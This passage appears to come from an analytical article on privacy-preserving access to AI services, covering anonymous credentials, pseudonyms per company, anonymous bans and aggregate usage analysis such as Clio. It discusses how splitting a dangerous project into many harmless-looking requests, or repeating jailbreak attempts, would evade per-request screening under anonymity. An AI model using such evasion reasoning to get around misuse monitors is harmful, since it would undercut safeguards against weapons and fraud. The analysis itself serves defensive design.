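One commenter, a former Hugging Face engineer, pointed out that a company could use the length of the answers and the time they take to generate to work out which requests came from the same person. Charging for a few fixed sizes would hide some of this information but add an estimated 20–40% to the cost. Others noted that what people write can reveal who they are. Another commenter, under *ZK API Usage Credits*, objected that the deposit is public, so anyone who can connect it to a person knows that this person uses the service.

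One developer has posted a demo of the scheme, but it leaves out the anonymous rate limits and penalties. No one has deployed the scheme at scale. It also doesn't enforce a limit per person, because a rich user can make as many deposits as they like.

### Who would vouch for the user

A limit per person needs an issuer that gives each person only one credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed credentials that prove the holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer such as a government would check people once, and they would then use a different pseudonym with each online service. This would stop one person from opening twenty accounts on one service, but they could still pay nineteen other people for the use of their accounts.

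One existing system, World ID, issues a credential after scanning a person's irises. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published limits depend instead on purchases, account history and ordinary ID checks.

Browser makers are working on something weaker but easier to issue. *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project with Firefox, Chrome and Edge, in June 2026. A website that already knows a user acts as an "anchor" and vouches for them anonymously to other sites. The anchor might know that the user pays for a subscription or has a verified phone number. The forum thread *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass* quotes the proposal as listing "private AI searches" among the possible uses.

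The user exchanges the anchor's endorsement for a credential from the site they want to visit. That site learns only that one of the anchors it trusts endorsed the user. The site can later raise or lower the user's allowance without seeing the balance.

Hiding the anchor protects users, because its name might reveal where they bank or which VPN they pay for. But Mozilla points out that a site then has to give every newcomer the same access, set at the level of its weakest anchor. If an AI company accepted both passports and phone numbers, an attacker could buy a phone verification for 10 cents and start with the same allowance as someone who showed a passport. The company would do better to accept only anchors with equally strict checks, though fewer people could then get in.

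PACT is at an early stage. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), which describes its underlying design, is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted. Per-period quotas are a secondary goal of that design. Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

An AI company could also issue the credentials itself. It would know who its customers were but not which customer sent which request. This approach wouldn't require a new industry of issuers, but customers would still have to trust the company with their passports.

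### How long an anonymous ban can last

With a hidden balance, a company can ban someone by refusing to issue the next token. It then has to stop that person from getting a new credential without knowing who they are.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way to authenticate automated programs that visit websites. A program can use its endorsement to get a credential for each site only once in a set period. If a site cuts the program off, the program can't get another credential for that site until the next period. The site won't recognise the program then, so a ban can't last longer than one period.

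If an AI company set the period to a year, an honest user who lost the phone holding their credential might have to wait as long as a banned user, up to a year, because the company couldn't tell them apart. Users who backed up their credential would avoid this. A one-month period would shorten the wait for honest users, but it would also let an attacker return within a month of each ban.

### What the company can no longer see

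These designs can limit how many requests each person makes, but they hide which requests came from the same person, so the company can't monitor a user's history. If Alice asks forty harmless-looking questions that add up to one dangerous project, the company sees forty valid tokens mixed with everyone else's. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system doesn't support auditing or lists of banned users, and that it makes patterns of misuse harder to detect.

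The company can still screen each request and refuse to answer it. But if it also deletes the text, it can't go back and look for what the screening missed. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that no personal data remain after the answer, even in logs. Losing the ability to check later may be acceptable for a service that mostly summarises messages, but it would matter much more for a model that can break into computer networks.

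An ACT balance can serve as a very crude record of a user's past requests. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, so that a user who makes several soon runs out. If an ordinary request uses one credit and a suspicious one uses 20, five suspicious requests use up a balance of 100. This would work against someone who keeps trying jailbreaks, but not against Alice, because the company would judge each of her forty questions harmless and deduct only one credit for it.

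### A pseudonym for each company

A more useful compromise is a pseudonym that stays the same within each company but differs between companies. Alice's device could calculate it from her secret and the company's name. Anthropic would see all her conversations with its models under one pseudonym, OpenAI would see all her conversations with its models under another, and the companies couldn't match them by comparing pseudonyms.

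This gives a monitor the stable identifier it needs, and it makes bans last if each person can get only one credential. An ordinary account with a made-up name already works as a pseudonym, but its owner can open another. ARC wouldn't provide a stable identifier even if work on it resumed. *IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (Trouton, 2025) reports that a question about pseudonyms at a 2025 meeting received the answer that every tag is meant to be unique.

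The company would still hold a long record of what Alice asked, which might be enough to identify her. Companies also couldn't share lists of banned users, and police who found a serious plot under a pseudonym would need other evidence to identify the user. For most misuse that builds up over many requests, though, a pseudonym seems to give a monitor nearly everything it needs.

### Revealing a name after a violation

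A company could also give an outside body the means to identify Alice. Her device would attach an encrypted copy of her identity to each request, with a proof that it was genuine. The outside body would hold the key and use it only after deciding that she had broken the rules. Several organisations could each hold part of the key, so that no single one could identify her.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a violation. Anyone can check mathematically whether a ticket has been reused, but whether a question about a virus is dangerous depends on who is asking and why. Because most people flagged for serious misuse are likely to be innocent, the outside body couldn't reveal every flagged name. If it examined each case properly, its reviewers might have only one request to go on. Crapis and Buterin avoid this problem by taking the user's money without revealing their name.

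### Looking at groups of conversations

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) studies how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the steps. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details, then software groups similar summaries. The system discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and describes each of the others. Finally, another model checks the descriptions for private information.

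A system like this could reveal a new kind of fraud that thousands of people had started using. It would probably miss one person's weapons project, because a dozen unusual conversations would fall below the threshold. The same threshold protects someone with a rare illness, so lowering it would expose innocent people as well.

These steps also do not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from the system's output. The company also starts with the original conversations, and if it keeps them, hackers or a court could still obtain them.

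Anonymous credentials would also prevent Clio from discarding groups that contain too few users, because a company that can't link requests can't tell 50 users from one person who asked 50 times. Giving each user a separate pseudonym for each company would restore that check. OpenAI's system for customers with zero data retention keeps related conversations linked but hides the text from its staff, so it is more likely to detect one person's project.
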